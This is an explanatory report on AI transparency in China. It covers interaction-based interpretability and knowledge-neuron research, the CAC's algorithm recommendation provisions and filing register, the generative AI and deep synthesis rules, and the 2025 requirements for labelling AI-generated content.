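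They checked the theory on the language models OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and the Chinese Aquila-7B. They selected ten words from each of 1,000 sentences, giving 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations per sentence. They counted an interaction as important if it was at least 5% as strong as the strongest one. On average, they found 29 important interactions for OPT, 51 for LLaMA and 30 for Aquila, well below the theoretical limits of 184 to 293. The counts varied widely, with a standard deviation of 52 for OPT.

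The second condition failed for 10% to 15% of the sentences. Qihan Ren and colleagues reply that the models had probably not finished learning because language is so diverse, and that those sentences still produced only 43 to 80 important interactions on average. They also list tasks where the theory fails, such as judging whether a string of digits contains an odd number of 1s. Every digit matters in that task, because hiding one can reverse the answer. The group considers such tasks atypical of classification, which seems right for sorting photographs but is less reassuring for a model that does exact arithmetic.

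A more practical objection is the amount of computation the method needs. Each added word doubles the number of masked inputs, so 20 words need about a million runs and 30 need about a billion. The method would be practical for a loan model with ten inputs, but not for a long conversation. Jie Ren and colleagues acknowledge that it is "far from" computationally efficient. For a long text, someone has to choose which words to study, and will learn little about the others.

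The results also depend on which value replaces a hidden input. Jie Ren and colleagues call the best choice an open problem, and they adjust the replacement values to reduce the number of patterns. They limit the distortion by allowing only small adjustments around the average, but some of the simplicity still comes from the analyst's adjustments rather than the network.

It is also debatable whether the patterns should be called "concepts". Qihan Ren and colleagues say they do not address the cognitive side of that question, and a later version of their paper replaced "symbolic concepts" in the title with "interaction primitives". They concede that it is "still hard to say" that interactions are the ultimate explanation of a network, partly because nobody yet knows how to use them to tell memorisation from reasoning.

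Researchers still use the method. *INTER* (2025) applied it to hallucination in models that describe images. Studies from 2026 use it to examine fine-tuning, how small changes in wording alter a model's answers, and the training of one model on another's outputs. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) compares language models and reports 50 to 150 interactions for a typical input. Some of this newer evidence is weaker than it looks. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) presents the close match between interactions and model outputs as empirical support, but the arithmetic guarantees that match when all the interactions are kept.

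The method's main attraction for a foreign tester is that it needs only the model's scores on masked inputs, not its parameters, as long as the company's interface returns probabilities. Comparisons between two models are harder to interpret. Jie Ren and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same design but different random starting values. For one design, the overlap between their patterns was only about 0.28 to 0.40, where 1 would mean identical. So a poor match between two models would not show that their developers had trained them on different data or for different purposes.

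### Neurons that seem to hold facts

A team from Peking University and Microsoft looked inside the network instead. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai and colleagues proposed that a language model stores facts in particular neurons. They studied the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Each of its layers has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. *Kformer* (2022) gives the formula for the feed-forward part, leaving out some constants:

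FFN(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

The layer compares its input x with each row of K. Each comparison sets the activation of one neuron, which determines how much of the corresponding row of V goes into the output. This is rather like a filing system, where K holds the labels and V holds the contents.

Dai and colleagues looked for the neurons associated with a fact by giving the model a sentence with a gap, such as "The capital of Ireland is __". They then used integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the answer "Dublin". This technique raises a neuron's activation in small steps from zero to its actual value and adds up the effect on the probability of the right answer. Neurons with high totals are candidates, but some may respond to the wording rather than the fact, so the researchers compared differently worded prompts for the same fact and kept the neurons that recurred.

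The team supported its hypothesis by changing the activations. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) summarises the finding that the model expresses a fact more strongly when these neurons are more active. This intervention is better evidence than a correlation, but it shows only that the neurons affect whether the model expresses the fact, which they could do without storing it.

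In *What does the knowledge neuron thesis have to do with knowledge?*, Niu and colleagues call the thesis an oversimplification at best, partly because the same editing methods can change a model's grammar as well as its facts. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) cites this critique and looks for groups of components that work together across layers. The 2024 study of factual recall simply assumes that the same neurons express a fact in every context. If that assumption fails, inactive neurons do not prove that the model is not using the fact.

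Researchers still search for knowledge neurons, and *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends the search to models that handle images as well as text. But interpretability research was slow to reach the most capable systems. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, reviewed Chinese papers on the safety of advanced models from April 2023 to May 2024. It reported that interpretability made up a much smaller share than other topics, partly because much of the interpretability work used smaller models. Chinese laboratories have since taken up sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to look for concepts spread across many neurons.

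The dispute over single neurons matters to anyone checking whether a developer has removed dangerous knowledge from a model. Silencing a few neurons may stop the model from stating a fact in reply to the prompts the developer tried, but leave other ways of retrieving it intact.

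## 2022: the recommendation algorithm rules and the filing register

The right to an explanation in the Personal Information Protection Law depends on someone asking about a decision. The provisions on recommendation algorithms, which took effect four months after that law, on 1 March 2022, impose duties that apply whether or not anyone asks. Companies must tell users that an algorithm is at work, publish an outline of it and, in many cases, file details with the CAC. The CAC issued the provisions jointly with MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the State Administration for Market Regulation. *Provisions on the Administration of Algorithm Recommendation of Internet Information Services* (2025), an entry in the OECD's policy database, still listed them as active and binding in December 2025.

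The rules cover more than recommendation algorithms. Article 2 includes algorithms that generate content, personalise recommendations, rank items, search and filter, or dispatch work and make decisions, as long as a company uses them to provide information to users online. It applies to news feeds, search engines and the software that assigns orders to couriers, and it turned out to apply to chatbots too.

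### Who learns what

Seven articles bear most directly on openness. The table follows the English text in Toner, Creemers and Webster's *Translation* (2022).

| Article | What it requires | Does it bind? | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Respect for "openness and transparency", among other principles | Yes in wording, but no penalty attaches to it | Not specified |
| 12 | More transparent and explainable rules for searching, ranking and displaying content | No, it only "encourages" this | Not specified |
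| 16 | Clear notice that an algorithm is in use; publication of its basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms | Yes, with fines | Users and the public |
| 17 | A non-personalised option or an off switch; control over user tags; an explanation where the algorithm has a major influence on users' rights | Yes, with fines | The user |
| 20 | Protection of workers' pay and rest in systems that dispatch work | Yes, with penalties under other laws | Nobody |
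| 24 | Filing of the algorithm | Yes, with fines | The CAC, and the public in summary |
| 28 | Cooperation with inspections, including technical and data support | Yes, with penalties under other laws | The CAC and other regulators |

The fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and apply only to companies that refuse to correct a violation or commit a serious one. These sums would be trivial for a large platform, but the accompanying order to suspend information updates would amount to a temporary shutdown of a news feed. Where another law has its own penalties, those apply instead, so a company that breaks both Article 17 and the Personal Information Protection Law could face the latter's much larger fines.

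Article 12 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Internet Information Service Algorithm Recommendation Management Regulations* (2022) uses the word 可解释性 (explainability). Toner and colleagues translate it as "understandability", while an automatic translation of the regulator's page has "interpretability". The choice matters less than usual here because the article is about rules for ranking and display. A company could follow the advice by describing its ranking rules clearly, without studying the inside of any neural network.

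Of the binding provisions, Article 20 does the least for transparency. It requires delivery and ride-hailing platforms to improve their algorithms for allocating orders, calculating pay and setting working time, but not to show workers how those algorithms work. A courier might try to rely on Article 17 instead, but it would apply only if couriers count as "users" of the platform, a term the provisions do not define.

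### What changed from the draft

The CAC had published a draft for comment in August 2021, available in English in an earlier *Translation* (2021) by the same three translators. That draft made Article 12 mandatory, with fines for companies that ignored it. By December, "shall" had become "are encouraged to", and Article 12 was no longer on the list of punishable violations.

The final version weakened the explanation clause in some respects and strengthened it in another. Under the draft, users who believed that an algorithm had a major influence on their rights could demand an explanation and measures to improve or remedy the situation. The final Article 17 instead requires the company to explain, and to bear liability "according to the law", where the algorithm does have a major influence. A user's belief that the influence is major is therefore no longer enough, and users have lost the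 express claim to a remedy. However, the final version puts the clause among the duties that carry fines, whereas the draft left violations of it to other laws.

Several smaller edits also favoured companies. The draft required them to publish their algorithms' "operational mechanisms", but the final text requires only the "main" ones. It also removed users' power to revise the tags that a platform attaches to them, though they can still choose or delete tags, and it dropped a ban on discriminatory or biased tags. The maximum fine, however, rose from 30,000 to 100,000 yuan.

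The final rules changed the draft's requirements for keeping logs, an edit that received little attention. The draft required companies to keep the logs of their recommendation services for at least six months and give them to law enforcement on request. The final Article 28 refers only to "network" logs, kept in accordance with the law. A network log might record that a user connected at 9:15 but not which videos the system considered or how it scored them. Without that information, nobody can reconstruct why one of the videos came first.

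### Filing an algorithm, step by step

*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) reconstructs the filing procedure from the CAC's rules, user manual and report templates. The following sequence draws on that account and the provisions.

1. The company works out whether its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilisation capability". The rules do not define either phrase. In practice, according to Pi and colleagues, every AI service open to the public has to file, including image generators and programming interfaces that users can reach.
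2. It identifies itself with a business licence, its website or app registration, identity documents for its legal representative and for the person responsible for the algorithm, and a signed letter of commitment.
3. It describes the algorithm, including its data sources, architecture and logic, and uploads a self-assessment report on its safety.
4. It describes the product: where users encounter the algorithm, how many use it each month, how they can control personalisation and how the service protects minors.
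5. It writes a short text for the public in non-technical language.
6. The CAC or its provincial office has 30 working days to issue a filing number and publish the entry, or to reject an incomplete file and give reasons. The company must then display the number in its app or on its website, with a link to the public text.
7. It reports any change within 10 working days, and cancels the filing within 20 working days of closing the service. The draft had allowed only 5 working days for changes and, in its Chinese text, required cancellation 30 working days *before* a service closed.

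The self-assessment report has a separate template for each of seven categories. The categories correspond to the five kinds of algorithm in Article 2, except that the CAC separates search from filtering and splits generative AI by whether the customer is a business or the end user. Every template covers risk mitigation and users' rights, but the other subjects vary.

| Category | What else the report must cover |
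|---|---|
| Personalised recommendation | Governance and diversity of content |
| Information retrieval | Governance and diversity of content |
| Content filtering | Governance of content |
| Ranking and selection | Governance and diversity of content |
| Dispatch and decision-making | Evaluation of decisions; model security |
| Generative AI as technical support for businesses | Model security; data security |
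| Generative AI services for end users | Governance of content; model security; data security |

None of the templates has a heading for explainability. Only the template for dispatch systems calls for an evaluation of the algorithm's decisions. This might be the part a courier would most want to read, but the report goes only to the CAC.

Experts disagree about whether filing amounts to a licence. Pi and colleagues call the system "pre-market approval". Articles 24 and 25 suggest something milder, because a company has 10 working days after launch to file and needs only complete paperwork to receive a filing number. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes the same disagreement over generative AI. It quotes the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who says lawyers have observed that many firms now merely register their security assessments, and the China analyst Matt Sheehan,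 who writes that regulators in practice began to treat registration more like licensing.

Both descriptions can be true of different services. Pi and colleagues themselves describe the review of ordinary algorithm filings as a procedural check through an online system. They reserve the term "substantive review", which involves testing and repeated consultations, for the separate filing of large models. But some app stores refuse to list a new app without an algorithm filing number, which makes filing a condition of launch whatever Article 24 allows. A filing number for an ordinary recommendation algorithm therefore shows an outsider that the company submitted a complete file, but it is not good evidence that an official tested the algorithm.

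### Weibo's hot-search list, in public and in the file

The CAC published its first 30 entries in August 2022. They included algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, and most consisted of a single page with six short fields, such as "algorithm fundamentals" and "algorithm operating mechanism". Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, looked at the entry for the hot-search list on Weibo, a social media platform similar to X. In symbols, its description of the algorithm comes to this:

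score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate

Suppose one topic scores 50, 30 and 20 on the three kinds of popularity and has an interaction rate of 1.2. Its total is (50 + 30 + 20) × 1.2 = 120. Another topic scores 80, 40 and 30 but has a rate of 0.7, so its total is (80 + 40 + 30) × 0.7 = 105 and it ranks lower, even though more people searched for it. Readers of the entry cannot do this calculation for a real topic, because the entry does not explain how Weibo measures any of the four quantities. Sheehan and Du point out that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could more or less have guessed the formula.

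The formula also has no term for human intervention, although Article 11 of the same provisions requires platforms to have mechanisms for manual intervention and to promote content with "mainstream value orientations" in places including hot-search lists. A reader who took the formula as a full account of the list would be misled about something the law requires.

The CAC receives much more. Sheehan and Du used screenshots in the user manual to work out part of what it receives, and Pi and colleagues list further items.

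| Subject | Public entry | What a company must submit to the CAC |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Name and filing number | Business licence, identity documents and letter of commitment |
| How the algorithm works | A brief description, such as Weibo's formula | Architecture and logic |
| Training data | Nothing | The name and source of every open-source and self-built dataset |
| Personal data | Nothing | Whether the inputs include biometric or other personal information |
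| Risks | Nothing | Self-assessment report and preventive measures |
| Product | Name and main purpose | Access routes, monthly users, personalisation controls and protection of minors |

The list of datasets gives the regulator something specific to check, which could help an investigation. But Sheehan and Du found no sign that filing gives the government direct access to the algorithms or their code, contrary to what some observers had assumed. The CAC therefore relies largely on the company's own description unless it uses its inspection powers under Article 28.

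The CAC may also struggle to understand the information it does receive. Sheehan and Du cite a report that ByteDance staff had to use metaphors and simple language to make themselves understood at a meeting with CAC officials. That was one meeting in the early days of the system, and the CAC may have hired more technical staff since. In 2026, Pi and colleagues could not establish how officials check the files or whether they have the capacity to do so.

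A filing does not necessarily help in a dispute either. In the case of Tang's hidden post, the court could not connect the platform's filing details to the issue before it.

### 5,822 entries

Pi and colleagues used 17 Chinese and nine British official documents to compare the two countries' registers on aims, legal basis, scope, required information and publication. They also counted what the public entries contained, but did not try to measure whether either register works.

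By November 2025 the Chinese register had 5,822 entries from 3,787 companies and other entities. Generative AI services made up 67.3% of the entries, and generative AI as technical support another 20.0%. The remaining 740 or so entries covered all the recommendation, search, filtering, ranking and dispatch systems that the CAC had built the register for three years earlier. Registrations rose sharply from mid-2023, almost entirely because of generative AI.

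About 76% of the entities had registered only one algorithm. Tencent had the most entries with 33, followed by ByteDance (23), Baidu (19), SenseTime (16) and Xiaobing (14). Together these five account for less than 2% of the register, but the number of entries is a poor measure of a company's importance, because one ByteDance algorithm may reach more people than a thousand small chatbots. Subsidies may also inflate the count. Pi and colleagues note that Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan per registered algorithm, which gives some companies a financial reason to file.

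Taken together, even entries with little detail show which companies are active, in what kinds of AI and since when. DeepSeek, for example, first appeared in the batch of June 2024, seven months before the launch that made it famous. A foreign analyst could have noticed the company there, but the published fields would not have revealed how capable its models were, how it had trained them or which version it was running.

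The Cyberspace Administration of China's more recent totals cover the large-model filing, which is separate from the algorithm register. Its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) (roughly, "Notice on generative AI services that have completed filing") reports that 1,245 services had passed the large-model filing by 31 October 2026, and that officials had registered another 955 applications built on models already filed.

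Pi and colleagues criticised the CAC for publishing the register only as batches of Word documents, which anyone wanting an overview had to download and combine by hand. That criticism is now out of date, because on 9 November 2026 the CAC replaced the old system with a single site for filing algorithms, generative AI, deep synthesis and blockchain services. Its notice, *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026) (roughly, "Notice on the launch of the filing system for new internet technologies"), invites the public to look up filings there. The technology news site IT Home reported that visitors can search by company, filing name or filing number. This makes it much easier to check whether a particular service has filed, but the notice does not announce any new public information about how the algorithms work.

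### The British register

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is stronger than the Chinese system on public disclosure but weaker on enforcement. It covers government bodies, whereas the Chinese system covers companies. Central government departments have had to use it since February 2024, and roughly 80 records had been published by 2025. The public can read everything a department submits, including the system's design, its data, the role of human reviewers and the ways to appeal. But no regulator checks the records, and a department that fails to publish one faces no formal penalty.

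Pi and colleagues give the example of a tool that two English police forces planned to use to predict further domestic abuse. Its record lists the data sources and 46 risk factors, so a critic could argue that a particular factor is unfair. Weibo's entry does not make this possible. According to the record, the tool would also undergo an impact assessment before deployment. As of 2025 the assessment had not appeared, and the record did not show that the police had put the tool on hold, which Pi and colleagues learned from another source.

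The British record gives readers details that may be out of date, while the Chinese register gives them a summary of a fuller file that an official may not have examined closely. The British record is still more useful for checking a claim from abroad, because it contains statements specific enough to be proved wrong.

### Enforcement by campaign

The largest push to enforce the provisions began on 24 November 2024, when the CAC and three other agencies announced a campaign against "typical problems" with platform algorithms. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced CAC special action of clear and bright governance* lists the campaign's targets, which included manipulated ranking lists, harm to gig workers and price discrimination based on users' characteristics. The agencies also wanted to stop feeds from showing people increasingly similar content, a problem known in China as "information cocoons".

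The campaign had three stages, according to The Standard's *China launches campaign to enhance governance over algorithm issues*. Companies examined and corrected their own algorithms until 31 December 2024, verification of the results followed in January, and an in-depth assessment was due by 14 February 2025. Cai Ming, of the law firm Guantao, describes a checklist that came with the official notice. Its section on information cocoons covered whether users could choose their interests, whether measures against addiction worked, and how the platform managed user tags and protected personal data.

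Much of this repeats Articles 8 and 17, which had been binding for nearly three years. The agencies still had to ask for it, which suggests that routine supervision had achieved only partial compliance. Regulators also returned to delivery work. Xinhua's *Chinese authorities tackle algorithmic exploitation of delivery workers* (2024) reports that they urged platforms to inspect their algorithms and correct any controls that might exploit couriers.

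Self-examination and verification mainly inform officials. The public could learn more from another of the campaign's tasks, which the legal information service Delilegal summarises as making ranking lists more transparent. For Weibo, that could mean publishing how it measures the four quantities in its formula, or marking the topics its staff had moved up or down.

In January 2026 the CAC issued a trial "negative list" of algorithm practices that food delivery, ride-hailing, freight, e-commerce, travel and ticketing platforms should avoid. In May the CAC announced "tangible progress", according to Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026), though this was the regulator's assessment of its own campaign. A list of banned practices has an advantage over a duty to explain, because an inspector does not need the platform to describe its algorithm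 truthfully. An inspector who suspects price discrimination, for example, can request the same ticket from two accounts and compare the prices.

### Whether a platform can explain a recommendation afterwards

When the draft rules appeared in 2021, The Diplomat, an online magazine on Asian affairs, objected that they did not account for how recommendation systems work. These systems combine very many signals, many of which change constantly, and adjust to how users respond. A particular result is therefore often impossible to reproduce and hard to explain afterwards.

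The objection does not affect the general outline that Article 16 requires. Weibo's formula can stay the same while the topics on the list change every minute. The objection does apply to the individual explanation under Article 17, but much of the difficulty there comes from missing records. A platform that stores the inputs, the candidates, their scores and the model version can repeat the calculation a month later.

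In the dispute over a one-yuan delivery fee, a Beijing judge checked the platform's account against its back-end logs. The calculation was simple, but the case shows that a result can be checked after its inputs have changed if the company kept the original inputs. The 2021 draft would have required companies to keep recommendation logs for six months. The final provisions narrowed that duty to network logs, so the objection that inputs keep changing is stronger than it would have been under the draft.

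Even with records, a platform may be able to repeat a result without understanding it. In CSIS's *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a translation of a Chinese article from March 2022, the IT professional Xiong Jie calls an algorithm "auditable" if one can trace a prediction back to the features that mattered most. A linear regression, the simplest kind of model, easily meets this definition. Suppose a video app scores a new video by adding 0.6 points for each cooking video the user watched last week and 0.2 for each friend who liked the new video. With five cooking videos and one friend, the score is 3.0 + 0.2 = 3.2, and the cooking videos are the main reason for it.

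A deep network mixes such inputs through many layers, and the intermediate values often correspond to nothing in the real world. Engineers can still remove the cooking videos from the stored inputs, run the model again and see how far the score falls. Like the paired loan applications, this gives evidence about one cause, but it can miss causes nobody thought to test.

Xiong hoped the provisions would compel companies to choose algorithms that people can understand and audit. Article 8 requires companies to review their models regularly, but Article 12 only encourages explainability. The register has since filled with generative AI, which is built on deep networks.

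Xiong also tested the new off switches, which took some time to find. With personalisation off, the main page of Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, showed no more than three new items a day. It kept repeating old answers and never included anything from the site's list of popular questions. Xiong suspected that Zhihu was making the unpersonalised version dull so that users would switch back. A rough count by one person cannot establish the motive, and the page may have had little to offer without personal data. But anyone with an account could repeat the comparison without relying on Zhihu's description of its algorithm.

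## 2022–2025: deep synthesis, generative AI and the labelling of AI content

The 2022 provisions require a video app to tell its users that an algorithm picks their videos, but this notice does not help someone who receives a faked video from a friend and has never opened the app that made it. In the rules that followed, the CAC and its partner agencies mostly required companies to mark what their systems produce, so that the mark travels with the file, and to document their models for officials. They added almost nothing on explaining a result to the person who receives it.

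### Deep synthesis: marks, logs and real names

"Deep synthesis" is the regulators' term for using deep learning and similar techniques to create text, sound, images, video or virtual scenes. The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) define it to include question-and-answer dialogue, so they covered chatbots as well as deepfakes from the day they took effect, 10 January 2023.

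Article 16 requires companies to add a mark to every output without interfering with its use. Article 17 also requires a conspicuous label where the output might confuse or mislead the public, such as a cloned voice or a generated face. Article 18 forbids anyone to delete, alter or hide either mark. The provisions do not specify what the marks should look like, and regulators did not settle that until 2025.

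| Article | What it requires | Who learns something |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Tools that edit faces or voices must prompt users to notify the person depicted and obtain consent | The person depicted, if the user complies |
| 15 | Regular review of algorithms; a security assessment of tools that generate faces, voices or sensitive scenes | The company, and any outside assessor it hires |
| 16 | An unobtrusive mark on all output; storage of logs | Anyone able to read the mark; officials who obtain the logs |
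| 17 | A conspicuous label on output that might mislead | The public |
| 19 | Algorithm filing, with the number and a link on display | The CAC, and the public in summary |
| 20 | A security assessment of new products or functions that can sway public opinion or mobilise people | The company, and officials under other rules |
| 21 | Technical and data support for inspections | Regulators |

Article 15 comes closest to requiring explainability. Companies must periodically review, assess and verify how their algorithms work, but they don't have to share their findings outside the company.

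Several other articles govern what people say with the technology. Companies must check users' real identities, review users' inputs and the service's outputs, keep a database of features that identify illegal content, and refute false information made with their services. App stores must check that a deep synthesis service has completed its filing and assessment.

### The generative AI measures

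The CAC published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023 and issued the final version with six other agencies on 10 July, according to the Library of Congress's *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized* (2023). The measures took effect on 15 August.

Article 4 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires "effective measures to increase transparency" suited to the type of service, but does not specify who should receive the information. Article 10 is more useful to the public because it requires companies to disclose a service's intended users and uses.

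Article 8 covers annotation, the work of attaching labels or ratings to training examples, such as marking which of two answers to a medical question is better. The company must write clear and workable rules for annotators, train them, assess the quality of their work and spot-check it. These rules can show what the company wanted the model to do, but Article 8 doesn't require the company to publish them.

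Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people. Under Article 19, officials who inspect a service can require the company to explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, its annotation rules and how its algorithms work. (The English translation has "models" instead of "scale", almost certainly by mistake, because the draft had "scale" in the equivalent list.) The Chinese verb for "explain" is 说明, as in the 2021 Personal Information Protection Law, but that law lets the person affected ask for the explanation, whereas here only an inspector can.

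The Chinese central government's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) was stricter in most respects than the final version.

| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public only |
| Accuracy of output | Content "shall be true and accurate" | Effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability |
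| Training data | The company must be able to ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Effective measures to increase them |
| Information about the model | Whatever could influence users' "trust or choices", including the quality of the training data and the amount of annotated data | A shorter list, for officials carrying out an inspection |
| Security assessment | All services to the public, before launch | Services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people |
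| Retraining after prohibited output | Within three months | No deadline |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law applies | None of its own |

*Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (Pi, 2024) describes the data rules as changing from obligations to guidelines. That seems slightly too strong, because a company that took no measures would still be in breach. However, training on an inaccurate web page would no longer be a breach in itself.

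The change to the information about the model matters more for transparency. The draft left it unclear whether companies would give this information to users or only to officials, but it justified the duty by what users need to decide whether to trust a service. Someone relying on a chatbot for medical advice, for example, might reasonably want to know whether it was trained on textbooks or forums. The final text dropped the reference to users and required officials to protect companies' secrets. It also added the word "transparency", which does not appear in the draft's English translation, but the word suggests more openness than the disclosure duties require.

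Companies may not always be able to answer an inspector's questions either. Pi points out that the deep synthesis provisions distinguished companies that run a service from those that supply the technology, while the generative AI measures call them all "providers". A start-up that builds a tutoring app on another company's model counts as a provider, but it has no access to that model's training data or design choices.

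### Why explainability is nearly absent

Neither version of the measures mentions explainability or gives a reason for leaving it out. This omission needs some explanation, because the State Council had called for highly explainable AI in 2017 and the 2022 provisions had at least encouraged explainability for search and ranking.

The drafters may have left explanations to other laws because most generated content, such as a chatbot's poem, is not a decision about a person. The right to an explanation in the 2021 law does not cover such content, but it would still apply if a lender used a language model to reject loan applications.

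Feasibility probably mattered too. Between April and July, the drafters removed several guarantees that no company could give and required companies to make an effort instead. Companies also could not have met a duty to explain why a language model had written a particular sentence, at least in 2023.

But the text best fits the explanation that regulators were mainly worried about harmful output, which a company can deal with without understanding the model. Article 14 requires companies to stop generating such content, remove it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities. It doesn't require them to find out why the model produced the content, although knowing this could help engineers correct the model more precisely.

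### Filing a large model

Article 17 mentions only a security assessment and the ordinary algorithm filing. In practice, a second, more demanding procedure has developed for the models themselves. According to Pi and colleagues, the algorithm filing concerns a service and its effects on users, while the large-model filing concerns the model's training data, capabilities and safety measures.

The company submits the same identity documents and product description as for an algorithm filing. It also submits a longer self-assessment report, which covers data security and model security, and four documents about the model.

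| Document | What an official could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Model service agreement | What the company promises its users and forbids them to do |
| Annotation rules | Which answers the company's annotators reward or reject |
| Keyword blocking list | Which words the service intercepts |
| Evaluation test question set | Which questions the company uses to check the model |

The company submits part of the material online and deals with the CAC's local office in person. Officials test and evaluate the model and consult the company, which may take several rounds. The recommended standard GB/T 45654-2025, which includes test quotas, has become the benchmark used in practice. A successful company receives a filing number and must report later changes, as with an algorithm filing. It is unclear whether retraining a model without renaming it always counts as a change.

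Pi and colleagues note that this in-person stage has no explicit legal basis. A company whose model keeps failing therefore seems to have no clear rule to cite on how officials should test it or how long they may take. Without a fixed procedure, officials can also change their tests quickly as models change, which may be why the arrangement has lasted.

Applications that use an already filed model can follow a lighter registration process. This partly solves the problem of the tutoring app, because the company that built the model has already documented it. About 43% of the 2,200 services on the CAC's lists by the end of October 2026 had taken this route.

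The public learns little more than the service's name, the company's name and the filing number. The CAC does not publish the four additional documents, and its lists do not include the questions officials asked or the model's answers. Even if published, the documents would not explain why a model gives a particular answer. A large-model filing number is still better evidence than an ordinary algorithm filing number, because an official has probably observed the model's behaviour instead of only reading about it.

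### Labels for people and labels for machines

In 2024, videos used a cloned voice of Lei Jun, the founder of the phone maker Xiaomi, to make him appear to complain about traffic jams and holiday arrangements and insult people. The videos attracted more than 120 million views, according to Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. By then, the deep synthesis provisions had required a conspicuous label on imitated voices for more than a year.

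In March 2025, the CAC and three other agencies issued more detailed labelling rules, which took effect on 1 September alongside a mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* calls the standard the country's first mandatory national standard on AI. Trivium China's *CAC finalizes AI labeling rules* (2025) notes that the rules changed very little from the September 2024 draft, unlike the generative AI measures. Companies may have had less reason to object because labels don't reveal how their models work.

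The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) distinguish explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit labels in the file's data. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* gives an unofficial translation of the standard that sets the details. An image's explicit label must state that AI generated or synthesised the image. It must be at an edge or corner, and the height of its text must be at least 5% of the length of the image's shortest side. A video needs a similar label on its opening frame, shown for at least two seconds. Audio can carry a spoken notice or the rhythm "short long short short", which is Morse code for "AI".

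The implicit label is a short text with seven fields, stored in the file's metadata (the descriptive information kept alongside the picture or sound).

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Label | 1 if AI generated the content, 2 if it may have, 3 if the platform suspects it |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the service that generated the content |
| ProduceID | That service's unique number for the item |
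| ReservedCode1 | Optional security information from the generating service |
| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the platform distributing the content |
| PropagateID | The platform's unique number for the item |
| ReservedCode2 | Optional security information from the platform |

Anyone with suitable software can edit metadata. A company can use the two reserved fields for a digital signature, which lets others check whether someone has altered the label, but the standard does not require this. The example in its appendix uses a hash, a short code calculated from the data. A hash protects against forgery only if the calculation also involves a secret key, because otherwise someone who changes the label can calculate a new hash.

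The standard also permits, but does not require, invisible watermarks, which slightly alter the image or sound itself. A watermark can survive when someone copies an image without its metadata.

### One image, from prompt to post

Suppose a user asks a Chinese image generator for a picture of a flooded street and receives a JPEG of 1,080 by 1,440 pixels. The text of the explicit label must be at least 5% of the length of the image's shortest side in height, which is 54 pixels here. The service puts "AI生成" ("AI-generated") in the bottom right corner.

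The service also writes the metadata, setting Label to 1, ContentProducer to the company's identifier and ProduceID to a number such as 20260901-0001. No platform has distributed the picture yet, so the service repeats its own name and number in the two platform fields. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content* describes where the metadata goes in each type of file, which is a segment called APP1 in a JPEG and a different place in a PNG.

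The user could also ask for a copy without the visible label. Article 9 allows the company to provide one if the service agreement makes the user responsible for labelling, and the company must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The article makes no exception for the implicit label in the metadata, so the copy should still contain it.

When the user posts the picture, the platform must check the metadata, and what follows depends on what it finds:

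- If the implicit label is intact, the platform adds a notice that AI generated the picture.
- If the label is missing but the user declares that the picture is AI-generated, the notice says that it may be.
- If the label is missing and the user declares nothing, the platform has to look for the visible label or other traces of AI. If it finds any, the notice says that it suspects AI generation.
- If it finds nothing, the picture appears without a notice.

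In the first three cases, the platform also writes its own details into the metadata. A file may contain only one implicit label, so a second platform would presumably overwrite the first platform's name. The file would then show who made the picture and who distributed it last, but not any platforms in between.

A screenshot can easily move an image from the first case to the last. The new file normally lacks the original metadata, and trimming the bottom 5% of the picture removes 72 pixels, probably enough to cut off the visible label. The law forbids malicious removal, but many people take screenshots without meaning to deceive anyone. Once the metadata and label are gone, the platform has to rely on its detection software. In August 2025, TC260 issued six guides for companies, including one that sets out a framework for detection, according to MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling,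 detecting AI-generated content* (2025).

Detection tools miss some AI-generated content and wrongly flag some human-made content. When a platform suspects that content is AI-generated, the labelling measures require only a notice. A notice would have done much less harm to Tang, the user whose post about holiday jobs a platform hid.

An AI image's Chinese metadata label may also go undetected abroad. IPTC's *China and Spain introduce AI generated content labelling requirements* says that Meta, Apple and Google mark AI images with a different metadata property, Digital Source Type, which IPTC maintains. A foreign platform that doesn't also check the Chinese fields could receive a correctly labelled file and show its users no AI label.

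Viewers learn only that AI made the flood, but if the metadata survives, an investigator might also learn who asked for it, which the user may not realise. The fields name companies, not people, but the generating service may be able to match ProduceID to an account, and the deep synthesis provisions require the service to know the account holder's real identity.

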